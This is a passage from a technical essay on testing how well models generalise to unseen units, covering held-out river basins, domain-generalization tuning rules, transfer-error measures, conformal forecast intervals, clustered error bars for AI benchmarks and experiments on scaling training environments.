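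Feng and colleagues raised the score from 0.568 to 0.614 by adding each test basin's flow duration curve, which records how often the flow exceeds each level. But this curve summarizes the outcomes the model has to predict, so the higher score applies to basins with a rough record of flows. Only the 0.568 applies to a region with no flow data.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 162 basins into six clusters for *EvoBench*, a benchmark framework for environmental models. They grouped the basins by traits such as climate, soil and size instead of by location, and held out one cluster at a time. The table compares the median NSE on the held-out basins with the score in later years for basins in the training data.

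| Network | Known basins | Held-out clusters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.674 | 0.484 |
| Entity-aware LSTM | 0.633 | 0.529 |
| Transformer | 0.558 | 0.306 |
| TSMixer | 0.323 | 0.363 |

The entity-aware LSTM uses a basin's fixed traits to control which weather information enters its memory. It scored worse than the ordinary LSTM on known basins but better on unseen ones, so a developer who relied on the known-basin scores would have picked the wrong network for a new kind of basin. The difference of 0.045 on unseen clusters is larger than the variation of about 0.01 that Sun and colleagues saw between repeated runs on known basins. However, the comparison covers only six clusters, and *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (Funato and Sawada, 2025) cites recent work suggesting that the entity-aware design has limited ability to generalise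 from fixed traits.

Holding out a region does not always reduce performance this much. When Funato and Sawada trained a hybrid of simple hydrological models and a neural network on basins from a single region of Japan, it usually did only slightly worse than when the same number of basins came from all over the country. They attribute this to most regions containing the main kinds of basin. *Challenges and opportunities of ML and explainable AI in large-sample hydrology*, a 2025 review, reports that performance on unseen basins depends on how the training basins relate to them, and that varied and representative training sets work best. The type of model may matter too. Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023) report in *The Suitability Of Differentiable, Physics-Informed Machine Learning Hydrologic Models For Ungauged Regions* that networks combined with physical equations remain robust where data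 are very scarce.

### Why close neighbours raise the score

Neighbouring basins have similar weather, soil and rock, so a network can predict a test basin well by roughly repeating the right answer for nearby basins, even if it has learned little about how rain becomes river flow. Feng and colleagues argue that this shortcut works wherever gauges are dense but can fail badly where there are none.

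The variance model from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. In that example, the between-unit variance was 4, the noise variance was 9, and the expected squared error with unlimited independent training units was 13. Suppose the test unit has one neighbour in training, and the two units' lasting differences from the average, *u*, have a correlation of 0.8. If the neighbour has enough rows for its *u* to be measured precisely, the best guess for the test unit's *u* is 0.8 times that value. This reduces the unexplained between-unit variance to 4(1 − 0.8²) = 1.44 and the expected squared error to 10.44. The neighbour removes almost two-thirds of the between-unit error, which would return for a test unit with no neighbours in training.

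The share of units in training has a similar effect. When the units are split into twelve groups and each group is held out in turn, more than 90% of the units are in training, so most test units have close neighbours in the training set. Funato and Sawada object that few parts of the world have such dense records. On their 87 Japanese basins, an LSTM had a median NSE of 0.63 with twelve groups. When only 20 basins were available for training, the median on a fixed set of other basins was −0.61.

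### When random holdout is the right choice

Random holdout overestimates performance on new units only if those units will lack the neighbours in the training data that the test units had. If a water agency wants to estimate flows on ungauged streams between its existing gauges, those streams will have neighbours in the training data. Random holdout then imitates the real task, and holding out whole regions would underestimate the model's performance.

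For the office assistant, the developer should likewise hold out firms at random if the next customers will come from the same industries as the first ten, in about the same proportions. If the developer plans to enter a new industry, the test should hold out whole industries. Often the new units will be a mixture. With the invented figures above, if 80% of new units have a close neighbour and 20% have none, the expected squared error is 0.8 × 10.44 + 0.2 × 13 ≈ 10.95. A designer who doesn't know the mixture can report both scores and let readers weight them.

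*ML framework for global river flood predictions based on the Caravan dataset* (2022) uses two test sets. One contains basins from climate zones that are absent from the training data. The other contains 10% of the basins in every climate zone, with 80% used for training and 10% for tuning. Sampling within each zone is better than a plain random draw when some zones are small. If a zone has 5 of 100 basins, a random draw of 10 would miss it about 58% of the time.

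Grouping units into clusters by their traits and holding out whole clusters is the hardest of these tests, because the model must often predict outside the range of its training data. The average error across held-out clusters estimates the error on a new type of unit, if that type differs from the old ones about as much as the clusters differ from each other. It is a poor guide to the error on a new unit of a type already in the data.

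### Splitting by date

When conditions change over time, the designer has to hold out a period as well as the units. Nearing and colleagues held out both and left a gap between the training and test periods. Their model takes the previous 365 days of weather as input, so they removed all training data from within a year of any test data, at every gauge.

One test period may be unusually easy or hard. Sun and colleagues therefore tested on five-year windows, moving the window forward one year at a time and training only on earlier data. The LSTM's median NSE varied by less than 0.02 over five windows, while the entity-aware LSTM's fell from 0.649 in the first to 0.585 in the third. Neighbouring windows share four of their five years, so the five results are far from independent. To compare windows of different difficulty, they also divided each model's squared error by that of a simple hydrological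 model on the same window.

An AI developer can test a model on environments that other people built after its training ended. This lowers the risk of contamination, but it doesn't guarantee that the environments are new in kind, since programmers often adapt old ones. Newer environments may also be harder, so the developer should score an older reference model on them too.

### Tuning without the test units

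Training involves many choices besides the data, such as how fast to adjust the parameters and when to stop. Developers usually try several combinations of these choices and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, which is data they use neither to fit the model nor for the final test. In a held-out-unit test, the right source for the validation set is less obvious, because the combination that works best for the training units may not work best for a new unit.

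Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules on DomainBed, their 2020 collection of seven image benchmarks. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others with 20 settings, and used each rule to choose among the results. They compared ordinary pooled training with eight methods designed for new domains, including some that give more weight to domains with large errors and some that push the network towards features that look alike in every domain. The table shows the average percentage accuracy in the hidden domains.

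| Rule for choosing the setting | Pooled training | Best of the eight other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a held-back fifth of each training domain | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Best average score when each training domain is left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Best score on a held-back fifth of the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 |

No method beat pooled training by more than one point under any rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and repeated every random choice three times, so this was good evidence that the advantages reported for such methods had often come from weak baselines or uneven tuning. It did not prove the methods useless, and the networks were tiny by current standards.

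The third rule is invalid for a held-out-unit test because someone facing a new domain has no labelled data from it to use in choosing a setting. The clearest example is Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour is related to the label differently in each domain. Invariant risk minimization, the method from the previous section for removing misleading features, scored 70.2 there when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its setting on the test domain, against 58.5 for pooled training. With the first rule, the scores were 51.8 and 52.0 respectively. The method could produce a good classifier, but the researcher could not tell from the training domains which setting would do so.

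Choosing the setting that scores best on the test domain would raise the reported score even if all the settings were equally good. Suppose each setting's test score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 settings will then look about 1.9 points better than it is. If the researcher chooses by the average score over three test domains whose chance variation is independent, the excess falls to 1.1 points.

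Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. They compared settings chosen on the training domains with settings chosen on the test domains, using four combinations of domains from two large image benchmarks. The excess was 0.07 to 1.26 percentage points with one test domain, and using three test domains reduced it by 35% to 79%. The leak was usually small in these benchmarks, but differences between methods are often no larger.

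The second rule in the table is closest to the purpose of the test because it chooses the setting that works best on domains left out of training, but it did worse than the first. About four-fifths of the shortfall for pooled training came from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains. One was hidden for the test and another was left out for tuning, so each network trained on a single domain and could not learn that the role of colour varies. With dozens of independent groups, leaving groups out is probably the better rule. The tuning split should then resemble the final one. If the test holds out whole industries, for example, tuning should too.

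Later results have partly changed the conclusion about pooled training. Yu and colleagues reran ten methods, using several test domains where possible and starting from networks pretrained without image labels. A method called SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over many training steps, came first under both the old and new protocols, 2 to 3.3 points ahead of plain pooled training. Other rankings depended on the protocol. One method fell from third to eighth, below pooled training, and another rose from seventh to second. SWAD does not use domain labels, so its success does not show that a model needs to know which domain each example came from.

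Researchers can also tune on test units without noticing, by looking at the results and then changing the training. Sun and colleagues saw that their LSTM did poorly in arid and snowy basins, so they tried two remedies and scored them on the same test years. Showing the network these basins three times as often raised its NSE in arid basins from 0.381 to 0.473. In the moving windows, they used the weaknesses in one window to choose the changes for the next. There, both remedies together left the LSTM's NSE in arid basins almost unchanged (0.451, compared with 0.457 without them), though they helped some other networks. The first gain was more than twice the variation between runs and may be real for those years, but the moving-window result is better evidence of what to expect on new data.

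A simple precaution is to divide the units into three sets before any training: one for fitting, one for tuning and one held back until the final test. If the developer changes the model after seeing its scores on the held-back set, those units become tuning units and the next test requires new ones.

### Signs of a bad split

Most faults in a split can be detected in the results for individual units, which is a good reason to publish these results as well as the average.

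| Fault | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Near-duplicates in training and test | Unseen units score almost as well as new rows from known units, and the best scores belong to the units most similar to a training unit |
| Groups too narrow for the claim | The score drops sharply when the designer holds out related units together |
| Tuning on the test units | The model does worse on a fresh set of units of the same kind |
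| Too few independent units | A different random division changes which model is best |
| A kind of unit missing from training | One group scores far below the rest |

A quick check for near-duplicates is to predict each test unit by copying from its nearest training unit. If copying does about as well as the model, the test mostly measures how close the neighbours are. Funato and Sawada's experiment passes this check. With 70 training basins, copying the fitted weights of the nearest basin gave a median NSE of 0.13, while their method for inferring the weights from a basin's traits reached 0.58. However, the check can miss similarities that its distance measure doesn't capture. For example, two environments may look different but share a flawed scoring program.

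An average can also hide that a kind of unit is missing from the training set. In *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*, the median R², another measure on which 1 is perfect, is 0.545 for unseen stations, but the mean is 0.202. A gap this large means the model predicted some stations very badly. If those stations are all in one climate, the training half probably contained too few like them. If they are scattered across climates, the problem is more likely to be in the model or the data.

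A small drop in performance from known to unseen units does not prove that the split or the model is good. TSMixer, the weakest network in the EvoBench table, scored slightly better on unseen clusters than on known basins. It had learned so little about the known basins that being tested on unseen ones could barely lower its score.

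## Scoring unseen units and forecasting the error on the next one

To compare results across held-out domains, the test designer needs a score that means the same thing in all of them. Panel data usually provides one, since every hospital has a death rate and every river basin has a flow, but AI domains often have no common outcome. One environment may award a point when a repaired program passes its tests, another may record the profit of a simulated shop, and a third may use a separate model to grade essays out of ten. An average of these numbers has no clear meaning and depends mostly on the domain with the largest numbers.

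Converting every outcome into success or failure puts the domains on one scale but doesn't make them equally hard. A 30% failure rate may be the best anyone can achieve when predicting court decisions, but very poor when copying figures from invoices. Hydrologists handle a similar problem with the NSE, which divides each basin's squared error by the variation in its flow.

### Three measures of transfer error

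Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, use three measures of how well a model works in a new domain, which they call the target:

- Raw transfer error is the average error in the target of a model trained on other domains.
- Transfer deterioration is that error divided by the error of the same kind of model trained on the target itself.
- Transfer shortfall is that error divided by the lowest error that any model in a chosen set achieves after training on the target.

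The failure rates in this example are invented.

| | Contract review | Invoice processing |
|---|---|---|
| System with no data from the domain | 30% | 12% |
| Same system after training on the domain | 25% | 3% |
| Best available system after training on the domain | 10% | 3% |
| Transfer deterioration | 1.2 | 4 |
| Transfer shortfall | 3 | 4 |

A customer deciding whether to rely on the system needs the raw error, because getting 12% of invoices wrong may be unacceptable however hard the task is. A developer deciding where to collect data needs the deterioration, which shows that training on invoices would prevent three-quarters of the invoice failures, while training on contracts would prevent only a sixth of the contract failures. The shortfall is better for comparing systems across domains of unequal difficulty. Here it shows that the system is poor at contract review, despite the low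 deterioration there. A weak model can have a low deterioration because it learns little from any data, as TSMixer did on the river basins.

Both ratios become unstable when the best error is close to zero. A rise in failures from 0.1% to 1% gives a ratio of 10, though it may matter less than a rise from 20% to 40%.

Andrews and colleagues calculated the denominators on the same target data they had used for training. This was reasonable in their application because people gave different answers to the same question, so no model could reach zero error. But a large neural network might memorize every test item, which would make the denominator zero and the ratio infinite. An AI developer should therefore train the comparison model on one part of the target domain and score both models on the rest.

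Whichever measure the designer chooses, its average can hide large differences between domains. The rule in the earlier example had the lowest average error but was no better than guessing in half of all new domains. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. A report should therefore give the result for each domain, or at least the median, the spread and the worst few results.

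### A forecast interval from many splits

A customer usually has one domain, so the average error over all possible domains is of limited use to them. If errors vary between domains with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a test on 100 domains estimates the average error to within about 2 points, but the error in the next domain could still be 20 points away from that average. The range for that single error, called a forecast interval, stays wide however many domains the researcher tests, because testing more domains does not make them more alike.

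Andrews and colleagues construct such intervals under one main assumption, which is that the domains are exchangeable. Domains may differ from each other in any way and by any amount, as long as nothing known in advance marks out the new one. A trend towards harder domains each year would violate the assumption. It holds automatically if someone draws the new domain at random from the same list as the others. (A later section covers what happens to the intervals when it fails.)

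The method has five steps:

1. Collect data from *n* domains.
2. Set *r* to the number of domains on which users of the model would train it.
3. Train a model on every possible set of *r* domains, and score it on each domain outside the set.
4. Pool all these errors and sort them.
5. Choose a level *τ*, such as 0.95, and take the range between the quantiles at 1 − *τ* and *τ*, here the 5th and 95th percentiles.

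Suppose someone now trains a model on *r* of the *n* domains, chosen at random, and uses it in a new domain. The probability that its error falls in the range is at least

(2*τ* − 1)(*n* − *r*)/(*n* + 1)

With 44 domains, one training domain and *τ* = 0.95, this is 0.9 × 43/45 = 0.86. Someone who needs only an upper limit can use the 95th percentile alone, which holds with probability at least 0.95 × 43/45, or about 0.91.

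The proof counts ordered pairs of a training domain and a test domain. Adding the new domain to the 44 gives 45 domains and 45 × 44 = 1,980 pairs. Under exchangeability, the user's pair is equally likely to be any of these. The researcher has observed the 1,892 pairs that do not involve the new domain, or 95.6% of the total, and chose the range to contain at least 90% of their errors. Even if the errors for the other 88 pairs all fall outside the range, the probability that the user's error falls inside it is at least 0.956 × 0.9 = 0.86.

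At least one of the 88 unobserved errors will usually fall within the range, so 86% is a lower bound on the coverage. Andrews and colleagues also derive an upper bound, which applies if no two errors are equal. The table gives both bounds for 44 domains and *τ* = 0.95.

| Training domains | Coverage is at least | Coverage is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 82% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 68% | 92.4% |
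| 22 | 44% | 95.1% |
| 43 | 2% | 99.8% |

With 43 training domains, every split uses 44 of the 45 domains, so only one split in 45 leaves out the new domain. The theorem then guarantees almost nothing, although the true coverage may be close to 90%. If removing one domain barely changes the trained model, the errors from leaving out one domain at a time should be a good guide to the error on the next domain. But large networks can be sensitive to their training data, and the theorem makes no assumption about how the model learns.

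This limits the method's use for AI systems, because developers usually want to train on nearly all the environments they have. The method also takes a lot of computation. With 44 domains, it requires training 44 models if *r* is 1 and 13,244 if *r* is 3.

### One trained model and fresh domains

Developers of large models can use a simpler method that requires training only once. They train the model, score it on *K* domains that supplied no training data, and sort the *K* errors. If the next domain is exchangeable with these, its error is equally likely to take any of the *K* + 1 places in the ranking, so it is no larger than the *k*-th smallest of the *K* errors with probability at least *k*/(*K* + 1).

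Statisticians call this conformal prediction. Wu (2026), in *Computational Methods in Economics*, treats the standard conformal guarantee as the case *r* = 0 of the formula above, because the training domains are no longer part of the random draw. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) reviews related methods for groups, including some that predict a single outcome in a group with no previous data. Those methods would give a range for one patient at a new hospital, whereas the limit here is for a model's average error over the whole domain.

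| Fresh domains | Upper limit for the next error | Probability at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The worst error | 80% |
| 9 | The worst error | 90% |
| 19 | The worst error | 95% |
| 39 | The second-worst error | 95% |
| 99 | The fifth-worst error | 95% |

With fewer than 19 test domains, the probability that the next domain's error will stay within the largest error observed so far is below 95%, however many items each domain contains. With five domains, it is only 83%.

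The 95% is also an average over the sets of test domains that the developer might have drawn. An unusually easy set gives a limit that is too low. With 19 domains, the chance that fewer than 90% of new domains will stay within the limit is about one in seven. With 99 domains and the fifth-worst error as the limit, it is about one in 40. Testing on more domains therefore makes the limit more reliable, even when the stated probability is still 95%.

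A group of related environments counts as only one unit. In the previous section's example of 60 environments in 12 groups, the developer can draw one environment from each group. The error on an environment from a new group then has a 12/13 (92%) probability of being no larger than the largest of those 12 errors. Domains that the developer used for tuning do not count as unseen.

The limit applies to the measured error on a test of about the same size. With only 20 items per domain, some of the worst errors will be partly due to chance, so the limit will usually be too high as a limit on the long-run error in a new domain.

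### Predicting how people value lotteries

Andrews and colleagues used the many-splits method to compare economic models with general-purpose learning algorithms. Each model predicted certainty equivalents, the sure payments that people value as much as a lottery such as a 50% chance of $10. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 published papers, and each group was a domain. One paper on risk preferences around the world supplied 30 of the groups. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers.

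One of the economic models, expected utility, has a single parameter for attitudes to risk. The other, cumulative prospect theory, has up to four parameters and allows for people treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The two algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression, contain no assumptions about how people value risk. Kernel regression predicts from the answers to similar lotteries.

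When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the models within a single domain, both algorithms beat the economic models in 38 of the 44 domains, but the advantage was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

They then trained on one domain and tested on another. The table gives the 86% forecast intervals, with raw errors in dollars.

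| Model | Raw transfer error | Transfer shortfall | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The lower ends hardly differ, but the upper ends of the raw errors are about twice as high for the algorithms. The random forest still beat prospect theory in about 35% of domain pairs, though rarely by much. In the worst pair, the random forest's error was almost 33 times that of prospect theory. A researcher who looked only at typical pairs could easily have missed the difference.

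The extreme errors also show how wide an interval can become when it needs high coverage. With *τ* = 1, the interval runs from the smallest observed error to the largest and has guaranteed coverage of 96%. Its upper end is about $28,000 for prospect theory and $42,500 for the random forest. The largest transfer shortfalls are only 6 and 33, so the large dollar errors probably come from samples with very large prizes. A developer who uses the worst of 19 domains as a limit has the same problem if the score has no natural maximum.

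With three training domains instead of one, the economic models still had an advantage, but a smaller one. The random forest's interval shrank considerably, which suggests that a flexible algorithm gains more from additional domains. However, some of the improvement may have come from better tuning. Andrews and colleagues used the algorithms' default settings with one training domain, but with three they chose the settings by leaving out each training domain in turn.

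The comparison depended heavily on what counted as a domain.

| Domain | Number | Guaranteed coverage | Result with one training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of participants | 44 | 86% | Algorithms have much higher upper limits |
| Paper | 14 | 78% | Algorithms again do worse |
| Country, all from one paper | 30 | 84% | Raw errors are almost the same for all models |
| Lottery, all from that paper | 24 | 83% | Economic models have an even larger advantage |

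The algorithms did not do badly when moving between countries, but they did much worse than the economic models when each lottery was a domain. Participants in the 30 countries had valued nearly the same 28 lotteries, so an algorithm could do well in a new country by memorizing a typical answer for each lottery. Memorizing was useless when the lottery itself was new. Overfitting, or learning peculiarities of one group that did not apply to others, does not explain the main result, because it should also have made the algorithms do badly between countries.

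Andrews and colleagues conclude that the economic models are better at extrapolating to new lotteries. In their example, a group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility and a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery can both fit this answer exactly. If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Suppose a third group is given a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. Expected utility predicts about $10.80, while the tree still predicts $3.

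They checked this explanation by predicting how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory for each pair of training and test domains, using only facts about the lotteries, not the participants' answers. Using facts about the training lotteries reduced the squared error of this prediction from 2.57 to about 1. Facts about the test lotteries alone hardly helped. In three domains, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the random forest was trained on one of these domains, its error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for the other training domains.

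This is good evidence that the best model within a domain can be the wrong choice for a new one, and that a flexible algorithm needs training data that cover the kinds of input it will be given. The coverage figures are less certain, because 30 of the 44 domains come from one paper and may resemble each other more than the next domain will resemble them. The study is only weak evidence about large language models, because its algorithms had no pretraining and took only two prizes and a probability as input.

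### Why items are not independent evidence

The methods above count each domain as one observation. Many AI evaluations instead count each test item as an observation. This makes the results look far more precise than they are, because a system that gets a domain's conventions wrong will fail on many items there for the same reason.

The intra-domain correlation, *ρ*, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variance in item scores that comes from differences between domains, or *σ*ᵤ²/(*σ*ᵤ² + *σ*ₑ²) in the panel model. If each domain has *m* items, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be with independent items by a factor of

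1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the total number of items by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

Suppose a developer tests a system on 50 domains with 50 items each, and *ρ* is 0.3 (an invented figure). The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 2,500 items measure the success rate about as precisely as 159 independent items would. If the system succeeds on half of them, treating the items as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 percentage points, but the correct interval is about ±8 points.

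| Domains | Items per domain | Total items | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 159 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 163 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 305 |

As with training data, adding domains helps far more than adding items from existing domains. With 50 domains, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however many items each domain has.

The correlation differs greatly between benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates it at about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics problem, and about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. With these values, the 2,500 items in the example would be worth 67 and 845 independent ones, respectively. The correlation also varies between models on the same benchmark, so a value measured for one model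 is only a rough guide for another.

Qiu measured the effect on precision by repeatedly drawing 100 mathematics problems and scoring a small language model on them. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the score on the full pool of problems only about half the time.

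Even a small correlation matters if there are many items per domain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which concerns tests with harmful requests, calculates that a correlation of 0.1 within families of 25 prompts reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the number of prompts.

But some differences between groups do not add uncertainty. Qiu also grouped the problems in MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty, and found a correlation of 0.40. Ordinary intervals were too narrow when the mix of subjects and difficulties changed from one draw to the next, but wide enough when the mix stayed fixed. Similarly, if every deployment domain will contain easy and hard items in known proportions, the designer of a held-out-domain test can fix its proportions to match, and only the remaining differences between domains reduce the effective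 sample size.

### Error bars in current AI evaluations

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that AI evaluators use clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for grouped data. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. The clustered version adds the products of the deviations from the average for every two items in the same group, so it is larger when items in a group tend to succeed or fail together. If all domains have the same number of items, dividing the standard deviation of the domains' average scores by the square root of the number of domains gives nearly the same result.

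Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same questions in ten languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The MGSM figure implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question, so the invented value of 0.3 is realistic. Miller also advises evaluators to report the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

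METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which recalculates the time horizon on many random resamples of the data. Each resample draws families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. The intervals can be very wide. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

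The right way to resample depends on what would change in a new test. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compares three schemes for benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Resampling individual tasks suits independent tasks, resampling within each repository suits a fixed mix of repositories, and resampling whole repositories suits tasks that share features of their repository. To support a claim about domains outside the test, the evaluator should resample whole domains.

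Resampling domains fails when a test has only a few, because so small a sample gives little information about how much domains vary. With ten templates, Qiu's intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time instead of 95%. This rate fell to 53% with 40 programming tasks from two repositories, and to zero with a single repository. Widening the ordinary intervals with a correlation estimated from other data brought the rate to 93–98%. On SWE-bench, results from only three earlier systems were enough to estimate the correlation. This correction seems preferable for a test with few domains, if the earlier results cover more domains of the same kind.

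Evaluators also need to state which accuracy they are estimating. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of the second have wider intervals, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. According to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

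Neither measure covers new domains, which add more variation. The next table uses the earlier invented test, with 50 domains of 50 items, an average success rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.3. The last row assumes that success rates across domains follow a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions.

| Quantity | 95% range |
|---|---|
| Average success rate on new items from the same 50 domains | 48% to 52% |
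| Average success rate over all domains like these | 42% to 58% |
| Success rate in the next domain | About 4% to 96% |

A developer could truthfully report the first range, but a customer with a new domain needs the last one. The last range is so wide because a correlation of 0.3 at this average implies that success rates are spread almost evenly between 0% and 100%. Testing more domains would narrow the second range but leave the last nearly unchanged. Narrowing the last range much would require a system whose performance varies less between domains, or information about what kind of domain the next one is.

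Comparing two systems is easier if both are given the same test, because hard domains lower both scores. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question and clustering these differences if the questions come in groups. Suppose each system's average scores vary between 50 domains with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.8. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives a standard error of 3 points for the difference between the systems, while using the difference in each domain gives 1.3. A real improvement of 4 points would probably be indistinguishable from noise under the first calculation but detectable under the second. The same method can compare two versions of one model that differ only in the number of training domains.

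## Measuring what the number and variety of training settings contributes

A researcher can measure whether varied training helps by training copies of one model on different numbers of environments and scoring every copy on the same held-out environments. Plotting the score against the number of training environments gives a learning curve over units. Several teams have recently published such curves for language models, and all of them rise. Researchers can't easily tell how much of the rise comes from variety, because adding environments often also adds data, computation and environments that closely resemble the test ones.

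### Rows, units and variety

A training set can grow by adding more tasks from the same environments (rows) or more environments (units), which may all be alike. It can also become more varied without adding environments. The hypothetical design below changes one of these at a time, starting from 16 environments in four families, such as four kinds of office software. The last column shows the result of the earlier variance formula for a test environment from a new family, assuming that differences between families account for 3 of the 4 points of between-unit variance.

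| Training set | Families | Environments | Tasks in each | Total tasks | Expected squared error above the floor of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 | 0.82 |
| More rows | 4 | 16 | 800 | 12,800 | 0.81 |
| More units | 4 | 64 | 50 | 3,200 | 0.77 |
| More variety | 16 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 | 0.25 |

With these variances, quadrupling the tasks or the environments hardly reduces the avoidable error, while spreading the same 16 environments over 16 families removes more than two-thirds of it. Other variances would give a different ranking of these changes. A researcher who compared only the starting point with 64 environments from many new families would see a large gain but could not tell whether the number of environments or their variety caused it.

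Developers often use "environment scaling" for three kinds of change to training, which *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) names separately. Trajectory scaling collects more or better attempts at much the same tasks. Task scaling adds new goals, constraints or starting conditions but keeps the same rules. Environment scaling changes the rules: which actions are available, what they do, what the agent observes or what feedback it receives. In a simulated travel agency, for example, recording another attempt to book a flight to Rome is trajectory scaling, and asking for the cheapest trip through three cities is task scaling. Moving the agent to a hospital's scheduling software is environment scaling, the only one of the three that adds a unit in panel-data terms.

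Zhang and colleagues also give a test for whether two environments differ. It compares the probabilities of everything an agent could observe over a fixed number of steps, and takes the largest difference that any strategy from a chosen set can produce. If the difference is zero, the two environments are duplicates for the agent, even if their code differs. This is a good way to remove duplicates but a poor measure of variety, since renaming every tool could produce a large difference and teach the agent very little. Theirs is a position paper, and its main claim, that agents need environment scaling to cope with new rules, needs support from the kind of experiment described here.

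### What the experiment has to hold fixed

To separate the effect of new environments from the effect of more data, the total number of training tasks should stay the same as the number of environments grows, so that each environment supplies fewer tasks. A developer who builds another environment, however, would usually add its tasks to the existing ones. Measuring performance as the total grows is more relevant to the decision to build one, but it mixes the two effects.

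Total computation should also stay the same as the number of environments changes. In reinforcement learning, using the same number of tasks doesn't guarantee this, because a model may write much longer answers in some environments than in others. The researcher should also tune the hyperparameters separately for each number of environments. Hyperparameters chosen for the largest set may work badly for the smallest, which would make adding environments look more helpful than it is.

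Results from small training sets also depend heavily on which environments the sets happen to include. In the simplest panel model, where training only has to reveal the overall average, the expected avoidable error with four environments is a quarter of that with one. But if the researcher draws only one set of each size, and the set of four includes the single environment, the single environment will still do better about 27% of the time, because it may happen to lie close to the average. Four environments have the same chance of doing better than a set of 16 that includes them. A model that learns many things from each environment probably depends less on luck, but the researcher should still draw several random sets of each size.

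Repeated draws are less informative at large sizes because the sets overlap. Two random sets of 256 environments from a pool of 350 share about 187, so their scores will agree more closely than the scores of two sets built by different teams.

### RLVE: 400 reasoning environments

The idea that adding kinds of task can help more than adding data predates today's AI agents. Cobbe and co-authors (2020) reported a result of this sort for game-playing agents trained on Procgen, a collection of program-generated games. Wang and co-authors (2022), using more than 1,600 tasks, reported another for instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a language model on tasks that come with written instructions. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) cites both as forerunners of its experiment, which is the closest so far to the design above.

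They built 400 environments by hand. Each has a question template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. The model has to sort a list in one environment, solve a Sudoku in another, and find a function with a given derivative in a third. Many come from programming contests, but the model has to work out the answer without running any code. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. To check a proposed function, for instance, the program only has to differentiate it.

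The problems become harder as the model improves. Each environment starts at its easiest level and adds a harder one whenever the model gets at least 90% right at the current top level, keeping at most four levels in use. Raising the difficulty makes the comparison fairer to small training sets. In a side experiment with a single environment, either sorting or multiplication, a model trained only on easy problems soon solved them all and stopped learning.

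Zeng and colleagues held out 50 environments at random and generated 50 problems from each, 2,500 in total. They drew 256 of the other 350 at random for training and fixed three smaller sets within those 256, each contained in the next.

| Training environments | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | The above, plus division, sorting and a number game |
| 16 | The above, plus 12 others, including shortest paths and logical satisfiability |
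| 256 | The above, plus 240 others |

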